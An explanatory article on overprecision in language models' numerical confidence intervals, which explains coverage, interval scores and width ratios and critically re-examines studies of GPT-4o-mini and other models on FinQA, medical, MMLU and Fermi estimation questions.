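# Overprecision in language models' numerical confidence intervals, and whether models can adjust their stated uncertainty when told to

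## What makes a confidence interval too narrow?

Overprecision means being surer that an estimate is accurate than the evidence warrants. In numerical estimates, it appears as a range that is too narrow. To test language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for overprecision, researchers ask for a range instead of a single number and specify how sure the model should be that the range contains the true value. They check whether the ranges are wide enough for that level of certainty, and whether they widen when the prompt specifies a higher one.

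*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks models 1,000 forecasting questions, including how large the silver market's supply deficit will be in 2025. The answer was 117.6 million ounces. Suppose we ask a model that doesn't know the outcome this question twice, first requesting a range that it is 60% sure contains the answer, then one that it is 95% sure contains it. A good pair of answers would be 100 to 140 million ounces at 60% and 73 to 167 million at 95%. Both ranges centre on 120 million, because asking for more certainty gives the model no new information about silver. The 95% range is a little over twice as wide as the 60% range.

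Both ranges contain 117.6, but that proves little. A 60% range should miss four times out of ten, so a model whose 60% ranges never missed would be making them wider than the prompt requested. Checking the miss rate takes many questions. Even then, a forecaster could get the rate right with ranges too wide to be useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore propose that a forecast should be as sharp, meaning as narrow, as it can be while staying statistically consistent with the outcomes.

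The term overprecision comes from psychology. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish it from two other errors that researchers had also called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, so that the range of values one considers likely is too narrow. A student can be far too sure that she did badly, and a model can give too narrow a range around an estimate that is too low as easily as around one that is too high.

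### A belief about one number

Most papers call these ranges confidence intervals, but the term means something else in statistics, where a confidence interval is computed from a sample. For example, a biologist might measure 200 fish and compute a 95% confidence interval for the average length of the species. The 95% means that if she repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. Strictly speaking, it is not the probability that this one interval contains the average.

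A model asked about silver has drawn no sample. Its interval states a belief about a single unknown number. Statisticians call this a credible interval when the number is a fixed fact, such as the length of the Nile, and usually a prediction interval when the value is still to come. Qin and Andriushchenko use "prediction interval" for a lower and an upper bound between which the model expects the true value to fall, with the probability given in the prompt. "Belief" here means which values the model's answers imply are plausible, and how plausible. It implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

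These tests measure coverage across many questions. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) write that a 95% confidence interval should come close to 95% coverage "under repeated evaluation", and they use a test set of 500 estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover the state of Pennsylvania. The result describes a model's intervals over the whole set, so a model can have the right coverage on average while its intervals are too narrow for the hard questions and too wide for the easy ones.

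### Coverage, width and the interval score

The requested level is the confidence percentage given in the prompt. Coverage, which *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) calls the hit rate, is the share of questions whose true answer falls inside the interval. A model is calibrated at the 90% level, for example, if its 90% intervals contain 90% of the true answers. Coverage below the requested level indicates overprecision, and coverage above it indicates that the intervals are wider than necessary. If the questions are independent, the coverage of a model perfectly calibrated at 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 questions and about 1 point on 1,000, so coverage of 86% on 100 questions is only weak evidence of overprecision.

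Raw width is useless for comparing intervals across questions. An interval 40 units wide is far too wide for the number of doses in a course of vaccine and far too narrow for the number of pennies on Pennsylvania, which is on the order of ten trillion. Relative width divides the width by the size of the quantity, though papers differ on what to divide by. Qin and Andriushchenko use the true value, which gives 40/117.6, or 0.34, for the silver interval of 100 to 140. Bahaj and colleagues use whichever bound is larger in absolute size, which gives 40/140, or 0.29. With positive bounds their measure can never exceed 1, so wide intervals get similar scores, such as 0.9 for 1 to 10 and 0.999 for 1 to 1,000. A logarithmic scale separates these two intervals, since one spans a factor of ten and the other a factor of a thousand. Epstein and colleagues record their true answers on such a scale, as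 powers of ten.

Neither coverage nor width is enough to judge an interval by. A model that always answered "between minus infinity and infinity" would have perfect coverage, and one that always gave a single point would have perfect width. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler described in 1972, combines the two into one penalty, and lower is better:

score = (upper bound − lower bound) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the truth)

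Here α is the allowed chance of a miss, which is 0.10 for a 90% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value.

For a 90% interval, the multiplier 2/α is 20. If the interval is 40 to 60 and the truth is 55, the score is just the width, 20. If the truth is 65, the interval misses by 5 and the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. The interval 30 to 70 contains the truth in both cases and scores 40 each time. The narrow interval's score is therefore 20 points better when the truth is 55 and 80 points worse when it is 65. If these were the only possible values, the narrow interval would have the better expected score only when the probability of 65 was below one in five.

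*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020), which introduces the score to forecasters of COVID-19 cases, notes that the multiplier grows with the level. The same miss by the same interval receives a total penalty of 45 at 60%, 120 at 90% and 1,020 at 99%. Moving the upper bound up by one unit adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the truth lies beyond the new bound, so the move lowers the expected penalty as long as the probability of such a case exceeds α/2. At 90%, the best bounds therefore leave a 5% chance above the interval and a 5% chance below it, and the interval holds exactly the 90% that the prompt requested. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty by reporting what it believes.

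The score is in the same units as the answer, so a few questions with answers in the billions can dominate an average. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the bounds and the true value before computing the score. Averages at different confidence levels are also hard to compare, because the multiplier is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%. A higher average at 99% does not by itself mean that the intervals got worse.

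### Narrowness and response are separate failures

Researchers can compare coverage with the requested confidence level by testing a single level. They need at least two levels to measure a separate property, which is how much the interval for the same question widens when the prompt asks for more certainty.

The normal distribution provides a convenient benchmark for how much an interval should widen as the confidence level rises. If a belief is normally distributed, a central 60% interval extends 0.84 standard deviations to either side of the best guess, an 80% interval 1.28, a 90% interval 1.64, a 95% interval 1.96 and a 99% interval 2.58. A 95% interval should therefore be 2.33 times as wide as a 60% interval and 1.53 times as wide as an 80% interval, and a 99% interval should be 1.57 times as wide as a 90% interval. These ratios don't depend on the standard deviation, so they are the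 same however much a model knows about the quantity. For quantities that could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, it makes more sense to apply the ratios to widths on a logarithmic scale.

Beliefs need not follow a bell curve. If every value between two limits is equally plausible, the 95% interval is only 1.58 times as wide as the 60% interval. Under a belief with a sharper peak and heavier tails (the double exponential distribution), it is 3.27 times as wide. A measured ratio of 1.8 therefore doesn't prove that the model has failed, but a ratio of 1 does if the model is uncertain and the answer can take any value in a continuous range. Bahaj and colleagues illustrate their method with a question that doesn't meet these conditions, the recommended number of doses of the oral typhoid vaccine, for which their answer key gives 3. A model that is certain of this answer can correctly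 give "3 to 3" at every confidence level, and even a somewhat uncertain model has few whole numbers to choose from. On a test full of such questions, a flawless model would hardly widen its intervals as the confidence level rose.

The table shows how a model can have one of the two properties without the other. It describes four imaginary models whose best guesses are equally good, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The models differ only in the intervals they put around those guesses.

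| Imaginary model | Width at 60% | Width at 95% | Coverage at 60% | Coverage at 95% | Wide enough at 95%? | Responds to the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17 | 39 | 60% | 95% | yes | yes |
| Half-width | 8 | 20 | 33% | 67% | no | yes |
| Always wide | 39 | 39 | 95% | 95% | yes | no |
| Always narrow | 17 | 17 | 60% | 60% | no | no |

The half-width model widens its intervals by exactly the right factor, but its 95% intervals still miss a third of the answers. The always-wide model has correct coverage at 95%, but its intervals stay the same when 60% is requested. Correct coverage at a single level therefore doesn't show that a model responds to the instruction. A model that is calibrated at every level must also adjust its intervals to the requested level, because no fixed set of intervals can contain the truth both 60% and 95% of the time.

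Coverage can also stay nearly flat even when a model widens its intervals in response to a higher requested confidence level. Suppose a fifth model gives intervals a tenth as wide as they should be. It also widens them by a factor of 2.33 between 60% and 95%, but its coverage rises only from about 7% to about 16%, because most of the true answers lie far outside both intervals. Comparing the widths of the intervals question by question measures the widening directly.

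### Why the prompt sets the level

The more common way to study a model's confidence is to let it answer and then ask how sure it is, which gives a figure called verbalized confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a typical prompt, a separate request after the answer to "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a similar percentage, a version in words, and P(True), the probability that the model assigns to the answer being true.

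Bahaj and colleagues give the model a confidence level instead of asking it for one. Their prompt requests a lower and an upper bound and tells the model that it "should be c% sure" that the answer falls between them, with a number such as 90 in place of c. They argue that training does not generally teach models to inspect their own knowledge, and that a model may simply make up a figure for something as subjective as its own confidence. Training does teach models to follow instructions, so the prompt sets the level and the model only has to supply numbers about the world.

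Research on people gives an older reason to measure overprecision with intervals. Moore and Healy describe a quiz that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely the answer is to be right. Someone who gives too high a probability has both overestimated their performance on that question and been too certain of a fact, so researchers can't use the probability to separate the two errors. An interval for the length of a river makes no claim about the respondent's performance, so a series of intervals that are too narrow is more direct evidence of overprecision.

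Setting the confidence level in the prompt also simplifies the arithmetic. If every interval is meant to be a 90% interval, the analyst compares coverage with one number. Verbalized percentages have to be grouped into bins first, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that many models state almost only round figures. Most importantly, the experimenter controls the level and can ask the same question at 60% and again at 95% with nothing else changed. Any difference in width beyond the ordinary variation between repeated answers is then the effect of the instruction.

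A drawback is that the test now depends on two abilities. A model that returns the same interval at both confidence levels may have no usable information about its own uncertainty, or it may have that information but fail to apply the level stated in the prompt.

LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, measures the same belief by fixing the interval's width and asking the model for the probability. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the actual probability. In principle, the model's answers should agree with those it gives when asked for an interval. If its belief about the age at death is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 years, it should state 38% for a margin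 of 5 years, 68% for 10 and 95% for 20. When asked for a 95% interval, it should give one about 40 years wide.

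## What happened when models were told how confident to be?

In April 2025, Bahaj and colleagues published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, at requested confidence levels of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. They concluded that the models could not adjust their confidence when a prompt told them to. Newer models have since replaced both.

They used 6,926 questions with numerical answers. FinQA, a set of questions that finance experts wrote about companies' financial reports, supplied 3,262 of them. Another 2,058 came from medical exams, and 1,606 came from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, the team put every question to a model five times at each confidence level, which gave 25 intervals per question for each model and style of prompt. The plain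 prompt asked only for the two bounds, while the step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning. The team also tried merging the intervals, having the model revise them, and adding misleading hints, but the claim about instructions is based on the runs without these changes.

### Coverage at five levels

This is GPT-4o-mini's coverage with plain prompts. A calibrated model would have 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% in every column.

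| Requested level | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.0% | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| 70% | 16.1% | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

When asked for 95% intervals, GPT-4o-mini gave ones that were much too narrow, missing a third of the MMLU answers, 40% of the medical ones and 79% of the FinQA ones. At 60%, its FinQA intervals were still far too narrow, but the medical ones had almost exactly the right coverage and the MMLU ones were too wide. Bahaj and colleagues describe all the models as overprecise, which is true of GPT-4o-mini on MMLU at 80% and above but not at 60%.

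The older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had lower coverage on all three sets. As the requested confidence level rose from 60% to 95%, its coverage fell slightly, from 7.4% to 6.2% on FinQA, from 49.4% to 48.3% on the medical questions and from 60.0% to 59.4% on MMLU.

Some of this movement may be noise. To compute coverage, the team picked one of the five attempts at random for each question, and repeated the draw ten times. For GPT-4o-mini with plain prompts, coverage varied between draws with a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. If the 60% and 95% runs had used different MMLU questions, the difference in coverage would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a fall of 1.8 points is weak evidence of a real effect. FinQA's rise of 4.1 points is more than four times the corresponding standard error, so a real effect is more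 likely than noise.

But the effect is small. If the errors on FinQA followed a bell curve around the middle of the intervals, a rise in coverage from 17% to 21% would mean the intervals had widened by about a quarter. Widening by the full factor of 2.33 would have raised coverage to about 38%, which is still far below the 95% target, but the increase would have been easy to see in the table.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

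Averaged over the five levels, coverage with the two styles of prompt was as follows.

| Model | Questions | Plain | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | FinQA | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Medical | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FinQA | 18.3% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 68.0% | 80.5% |

GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on MMLU and 7 on the medical questions. GPT-3.5-turbo hardly changed.

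Wider intervals don't seem to explain the gain. Bahaj and colleagues' histograms show average relative widths for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU of roughly 0.275 to 0.375 with plain prompts and 0.225 to 0.325 with step-by-step prompts. If anything, the intervals became narrower while containing the truth more often, as one would expect if working through a problem improved the model's central guess. Many MMLU questions require a calculation, and writing out the steps helps with those.

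Step-by-step reasoning did not make models better at adjusting to the requested confidence level. With it, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MMLU was 81.2% at a requested 60%, 80.9% at 80%, and 79.6% at 95%. The model would have looked calibrated if it had been tested only at 80%.

### The claim that models cannot adjust their confidence

Bahaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the requested confidence level and the width of the interval. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a model that gives wider intervals at higher levels should have a positive one. Across the twelve combinations of model, question set and prompt style, the correlations were between −0.009 and 0.012, which is practically zero.

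The paper offers two explanations. Either the models don't understand what confidence means, or they can't adjust their confidence by following instructions. The paper favours the second because the intervals were relatively wider on the datasets where the models more often missed the answer. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average relative widths were roughly 0.56 to 0.62 on FinQA, 0.40 to 0.50 on the medical questions and 0.275 to 0.375 on MMLU. An interval that scores 0.33 has an upper bound 1.5 times its lower bound, while a score of 0.59 means the upper bound is nearly 2.5 times the lower. The paper interprets this pattern as evidence that the models have some sense of how hard a question is but can't act on the percentage in the prompt. Its conclusion is not entirely consistent with this interpretation, because it attributes the missing correlation to a "lack of understanding of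 internal confidence", which is closer to the first explanation.

The relative widths are weak support for either, partly because of how they are measured. The score cannot exceed 1 when both bounds are positive, but it can reach 2 when an interval runs from a negative number to a positive one. An interval of 95 to 105 scores 0.10, while an equally wide interval of −5 to 5 scores 2. Some FinQA answers are negative and many are close to zero, as expected for questions about year-to-year changes. Intervals on FinQA may therefore score higher partly because of the kind of quantity involved, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

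The prompt also contained a general instruction to set the bounds further apart the more unsure the model was. If the models did widen their intervals on harder questions, they were doing what the prompt told them to do. That would weaken the claim that models cannot adjust their intervals when instructed to, leaving the narrower claim that they did not act on the confidence percentage they were given.

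Giving wider ranges for harder questions also doesn't require understanding percentages. A model could have learned from ordinary text that people give broad ranges for company revenues and tight ones for drug doses, and could reproduce that pattern without having learned how a 60% range should differ from a 95% range.

People can also fail to adjust their intervals to the requested confidence. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of how people express and understand uncertainty, describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which software developers estimated how long various tasks would take. The developers' intervals were equally wide whether the researchers requested 50%, 75% or 90% confidence, though the developers presumably knew that 90% is more than 50%. A model that doesn't adjust its intervals may therefore still understand the percentage and be able to use it,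 so showing that it can't adjust requires separate evidence.

All of this takes for granted that the widths really were unresponsive, and the correlation is poor evidence of that.

### Why the correlation would be near zero anyway

Bahaj and colleagues correlated the requested confidence level with the raw width of the intervals, pooling all the questions in a set. The true answers in the study run up to about 9.8 trillion, but some are as small as the number of doses in a vaccine course. When answers differ this much in size, the correlation can be close to zero even if a model widens every interval as the requested level rises.

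The correlation between confidence level and interval width can be close to zero even when a model responds to the instruction on every question. For example, a model might answer 100 questions at two confidence levels. At the lower level, its interval is a billion wide on one question, perhaps about a national budget, and 10 wide on each of the other 99. At the higher level, it doubles every interval. The correlation between level and width over the 200 intervals is about 0.03.

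The arithmetic is short. Code the lower level as 0 and the higher as 1, and measure widths in billions, so that the 99 small intervals are effectively zero. The average width is 0.01 at the lower level and 0.02 at the higher. With half the intervals at each level, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between these averages, or 0.0025. The standard deviation of the levels is 0.5. The standard deviation of the widths is 0.157, and nearly all of it comes from the gulf between the budget question and the rest. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives

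0.0025 / (0.5 × 0.157) ≈ 0.03

Making the model more responsive barely raises the correlation. If it multiplied every interval by a thousand instead of two, the correlation would be 0.07, the highest any factor could produce.

The same calculation can use the study's own five levels. Suppose a model's beliefs followed a bell curve and it widened its intervals exactly as that curve requires. If all its intervals were of similar size, the correlation would be 0.98. If one of MMLU's 1,606 questions had an interval vastly wider than the others, the correlation would be about 0.007. If ten questions with equally enormous intervals dominated the set, it would be about 0.02. The correlations in the study are all between −0.009 and 0.012, and on MMLU their standard deviations over the ten draws are 0.008 to 0.014. At the one-question extreme, a perfectly responsive model and a completely unresponsive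 one would have been indistinguishable in these results. How close each of the three sets comes to that extreme depends on the spread of the interval widths, which the study does not report.

Measuring widths on a logarithmic scale would stop one question from dominating the rest, but pooling would still weaken the correlation, because the pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between questions rather than the effect of the instruction. Suppose the widths of different questions vary with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. Widening by a factor of 2.33 is only 0.37 of a power of ten, so a model that responded perfectly would show a correlation of about 0.06 between confidence level and width across two levels.

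### How much does flat coverage prove?

Coverage is better evidence because each interval either contains the answer or misses it, so a question about trillions counts no more than one about vaccine doses. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on the medical questions stayed at 60%, whereas one would expect it to have risen to around 95% if the intervals had widened by a factor of 2.33.

Still, coverage only changes when a wider interval includes a correct answer that the narrower one missed. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions exactly right, and its guesses on the other 40 are ten times too large, perhaps because it used the wrong formula. When asked for 60% intervals, it gives its guess plus or minus 10%, and when asked for 95% intervals, it gives its guess plus or minus 23%. The second set of intervals is 2.3 times as wide, but coverage is 60% both times, because the narrower intervals already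 contain the 60 answers it got right and the wider ones still miss the other 40.

Exam questions can behave like this, because a calculation often comes out either exactly right or badly wrong, as does a fact that a model either has or hasn't memorised. But it is hard to believe that enough of them do to account for the medical result. At a requested 60%, GPT-4o-mini's intervals missed about 815 of the 2,058 medical answers. If the errors had followed a bell curve, intervals 2.33 times as wide would have caught roughly 700 of those. For the full widening to leave coverage unchanged, almost none of the 815 answers could have been just outside the narrower interval. Yet the medical set also includes physiological quantities and percentages, where near misses should be common.

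So the flat coverage makes a full response very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a partial one. If the intervals had grown by 10 or 20%, and the model had either hit the answer exactly or missed it by a wide margin on half the questions, coverage might have risen by only two or three points. On FinQA, between 79 and 84% of the answers fell outside GPT-4o-mini's intervals, depending on the confidence level, so even a substantial widening could have left most of them outside.

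The paper's other measure, the deviation score, is based on how far the interval misses the true answer. For each question, the score is zero if the interval contains the truth and (m / (m + 1))² if it misses by a distance m. Because m is in raw units, a miss by 9 scores 0.81 whether the true answer is 3, where the error is huge, or 3 trillion, where it is negligible. The average scores therefore don't show whether the typical miss was a near one.

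### The widths that the study does not publish

Comparing the relative widths at each confidence level is the obvious way to decide the matter. Bahaj and colleagues define relative width separately for each level, but their histograms combine the five levels without labels, and no table lists the averages by level.

The captions suggest that each entry in the histograms is the average interval width for one confidence level in one random draw. If so, the average widths for different levels can't have differed by more than the spread of the entries. For GPT-3.5-turbo with step-by-step prompts on the medical questions, the entries range only from about 0.370 to 0.385, a difference of 4%, so the requested level can have had almost no effect on width there.

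GPT-4o-mini's histogram for MMLU with plain prompts is different. Its average relative widths run from about 0.275 to 0.375, so the widest is about a third above the narrowest. Picking different attempts at random should hardly change an average over 1,606 questions, since it changed coverage by only about half a percentage point. Some of the spread may therefore come from the model adjusting its intervals to the requested level. Even so, the change was much smaller than a bell-shaped belief requires. Widening a guess of plus or minus 15% by a factor of 2.33 doubles its relative width, from 0.26 to 0.52.

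The histogram also doesn't show whether the widest intervals came from the 95% prompts or the 60% prompts. Intervals should be wider at 95%, but coverage on MMLU was slightly higher at 60%, and the prompt's wording could have led the model to do the reverse. The prompt instructed the model to set the bounds far apart when it was unsure. If the model took "you should be 60% sure" to mean that it was rather unsure, it would widen its intervals at 60% and narrow them at 95%.

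### Two problems with the prompts

The prompt's wording may have had a more serious fault. It defined each bound by the chance that the answer lay beyond it. For a c% interval, that chance should be (100 − c)/2 per cent on each side, which is 5% for a 90% interval. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), which Bahaj and colleagues cite, uses this correspondence to compare 90% intervals with pairs of estimates at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The prompt printed in the appendix of the 2025 study has 100 − c/2 instead of (100 − c)/2.

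With the bracket moved, the printed formula gives 55% at a requested 90%, instead of the correct 5%. The prompt would then specify a lower bound so low that there is "only" a 55% chance of the answer being below it, and an upper bound with a 55% chance of the answer being above it. No interval can satisfy both, since the two chances add up to more than 100%. As the requested level rises from 60% to 95%, the correct chance on each side falls from 20% to 2.5%, while the printed formula's figure falls from 70% to 52.5%. A model that tried to take the printed figures literally would place its lower bound at the 70th percentile of its belief and its upper bound at the 30th for a requested 60%, and at the 52.5th and 47.5th for a requested 95%. The bounds would be the wrong way round, and they would move closer together as the requested level rose.

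The error may be only in the appendix, which shows the prompt as a template. The models received numbers, and the code that filled them in may have used the right formula. The prompt also ended by correctly telling the model to be c% sure that the answer lies between the bounds. But if the models did receive the wrong numbers, the prompt contradicted itself, and a failure to widen the intervals would be weak evidence of what the models could do with a clear instruction.

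Wording of this kind can affect the intervals people give even when it is correct. Haran and colleagues asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead, once as a 90% interval and once as a pair of percentiles. In both formats, the intervals contained the true temperature 74% of the time. But the percentile intervals were wider, averaging 33 degrees Fahrenheit compared with 24, partly because a few people gave extreme values.

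The other problem is that the published template has a place for the question but not for the financial report that a FinQA question is about. The original FinQA set supplies an excerpt from the report with each question. Without it, a reader asked for the percentage change in revenue between two years, for example, may not know which company the question refers to.

The results look like those of models working without the information they needed. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* reports 68.8% accuracy for GPT-4's exact answers on FinQA. In the test by Bahaj and colleagues, an interval only had to contain the answer, which ought to be easier, yet coverage was 6 to 8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 16 to 22% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 is a stronger model than either, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. When the team added hints generated around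 the correct answer, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FinQA rose to between 44 and 50%, which also points to missing information.

The intervals would still be too narrow if the report was missing. A forecaster who has to state the revenue growth of an unnamed company can still give a sensible, very wide 95% range. GPT-4o-mini's low coverage would then be a striking case of overprecision, because the model would have given fairly specific answers to questions it had no means of answering. But FinQA would be a bad place to look for a response to the requested level, because intervals placed almost at random miss most answers whether or not they double in width. Comparing the relative widths on FinQA and MMLU would also reveal little about whether a model can tell a hard question from an easy one, because only the FinQA questions would lack essential information.

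Missing reports are a problem only for FinQA, since most of the medical and MMLU questions make sense on their own. Coverage on those two sets stayed flat as the requested confidence level changed. This is the study's best evidence that the models did not respond properly to it, though the doubt about the formula still applies.

### Comparing each question with itself

A better test would compare intervals only within the same question. The experimenter would ask each question at 60% confidence and again at 95%, in separate conversations, and divide the width of the 95% interval by the width of the 60% interval. In the example with the billion-wide interval, all 100 ratios are exactly 2, and the size of the national budget no longer affects the result.

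The ratios should be averaged as logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. Suppose the width of a model's interval grows from 400 to 900 kilometres for the length of a river and from 200,000 to 500,000 for a city's population, but stays at 1,000 for the number of patients in a trial. The ratios are 2.25, 2.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1.78. A mean of 1 would indicate no average response, and a bell-shaped belief would give 2.33. The individual ratios are worth publishing too, because a mean of 1.5 could come from a model that always widens its intervals a little or from one that widens them a lot on half the questions and not at all on the rest.

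A model's intervals vary even when the prompt stays the same, so each question has to be asked at least twice at the same confidence level to measure that variation. If chance alone typically changed the ratio for a single question by a factor of two in either direction, the average over 100 questions would still be accurate to about 7%, which is enough to easily distinguish 1 from 2.33. Answers such as "3 to 3" for the vaccine doses have no width to divide by, so the experimenter has to count them separately. A model that gives a single number less often as the requested level rises is also responding to the instruction.

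Bahaj and colleagues could have calculated the ratios without sending another prompt, since they had five attempts at each of five confidence levels for every question. Requesting the 60% and 95% intervals in the same prompt would also help distinguish between their two explanations. If a model makes the 95% interval wider there but gives equal widths in separate conversations, it can put the two levels in the right order and fails only to apply a level when it appears alone. If the widths are equal even in the same prompt, the more basic explanation, that the model has no working grasp of what the percentage means, becomes much more plausible.

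## What happens when a model is asked to be almost certain?

The misprinted formula leaves some doubt about why GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed flat in the test by Bahaj and colleagues. In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues tested the same model with a prompt that gave only the percentage, and they requested much higher levels of 90, 95, 99 and 99.8%. Coverage was flat again. Averaged over the models, the 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time, so they missed it roughly 35 times as often as they should have.

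### A test built from school competition questions

The test, FermiEval, consists of Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something that is hard to look up or measure. The team took 1,000 of them from the question bank behind *SciOly Fermi Practice*, a website for students preparing for the Science Olympiad, a US school science competition. They used 500 to fit statistical corrections to the intervals and the other 500 for testing.

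Competitors answer with the exponent of the nearest power of ten, so an estimate of 2,000 becomes 3, for 10³, and an estimate of 5,000 becomes 4. They earn five points for the right exponent, three if they are off by one, and one if they are off by two. In FermiEval, the model also answers in whole-number exponents but gives a range.

For the question about covering Pennsylvania with pennies, the model might be asked for a 99% confidence interval from 10^L to 10^U, where L and U are whole numbers. A reply of L = 12 and U = 14 means between a trillion and a hundred trillion pennies. The model may reason briefly first, but it is told to keep the whole reply under 256 tokens, somewhat less than 200 English words. It is also told to give the same number for both bounds if at least 99% of the probability lies on a single power of ten.

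### Coverage from 90% to 99%

GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Epstein and colleagues report that coverage for the other two commercial models was also always below the requested level and stayed roughly constant as that level rose. Three open models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, were overprecise too.

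GPT-4o-mini's coverage rose by only one point, from 63%, when the requested confidence went from 90% to 99%. If its errors had followed a bell curve, widening the intervals by the proper factor of 1.57 would have raised coverage to about 84%. The errors may well have been more uneven, with some answers wrong by so many powers of ten that no reasonable widening would have reached them. But even if only half of the misses at 90% were by a single power of ten, widening the intervals from an average of 2 powers of ten to 3.1 would have raised coverage by about 10 points.

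### Why the scores rise so steeply

Epstein and colleagues also computed the interval score, for which lower is better, with widths and misses measured in powers of ten.

| Model | Score at 90% | Score at 95% | Score at 99% | Increase from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.92 | 55.58 | 237.57 | 8.5 times |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.96 | 63.73 | 321.91 | 10.4 times |
| Grok | 28.93 | 59.25 | 318.56 | 11.0 times |

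Most of the increase comes from the penalty for misses, which is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval at 90% confidence, 40 times at 95% and 200 times at 99%.

A calibrated model's score would change little between 90% and 99% confidence, because its wider intervals at 99% would miss less often and by less. If its beliefs followed a bell curve, its average score would be only 1.4 times as high at 99% as at 90%. If a model gave the same intervals at both levels, their widths would add the same amount to its score but the penalty for its misses would be ten times as large, so its score could rise by a factor of ten at most. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by a factor of 8.5, which is much closer to the result for unchanged intervals.

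The scores also give a rough idea of how far off the misses were. Epstein and colleagues did not publish the interval widths, but suppose that GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals spanned two powers of ten on average. The penalty for misses would then account for the other 25.92 points of its score. Since the penalty is 20 times the distance from the interval to the answer, that distance would average 1.3 powers of ten over all 500 questions, counting hits as zero, or 3.5 powers over the 37% of questions that the model missed. That is a factor of about 3,000, though a few enormous misses may have pulled the average up.

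Had the model repeated those intervals at 99%, its score would have been 261. Its actual score of 237.57 implies that the average distance from the interval to the answer fell from 1.30 to about 1.18 powers of ten, if the width stayed near two. The model may have widened its intervals slightly, since moving the nearer bound one power of ten closer to the answer on only about 60 questions would explain the drop. But a single question could also explain it if the model missed the answer by 60 fewer powers of ten the second time, which is possible because FermiEval allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

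By contrast, nothing in the scores suggests that the other two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok, widened their intervals when asked to be almost certain. Both scores rose more than tenfold, which could not have happened if the intervals had stayed the same. Unless the 99% intervals were more than 12 powers of ten wide on average, they must have missed by more than the 90% intervals did. Widening an interval around the same guess would not make it miss by more. A few wild guesses could again be responsible for the higher scores.

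### What whole-number bounds can hide

The answer format may explain some of this. The bounds can only move by a factor of ten at a time, so a slight widening of the interval could be lost in rounding.

Take a model whose belief about some quantity is centred on a million, or 10⁶, and follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. These are the exponents it should give:

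| Requested level | Exact bounds | Rounded bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.18 to 6.82 | 5 to 7 |
| 95% | 5.02 to 6.98 | 5 to 7 |
| 99% | 4.71 to 7.29 | 5 to 7 |
| 99.8% | 4.45 to 7.55 | 4 to 8 |

The model follows the instruction perfectly but gives the same answer at 90, 95 and 99%. Someone who saw only the rounded bounds would conclude that it had ignored the percentage until the last step.

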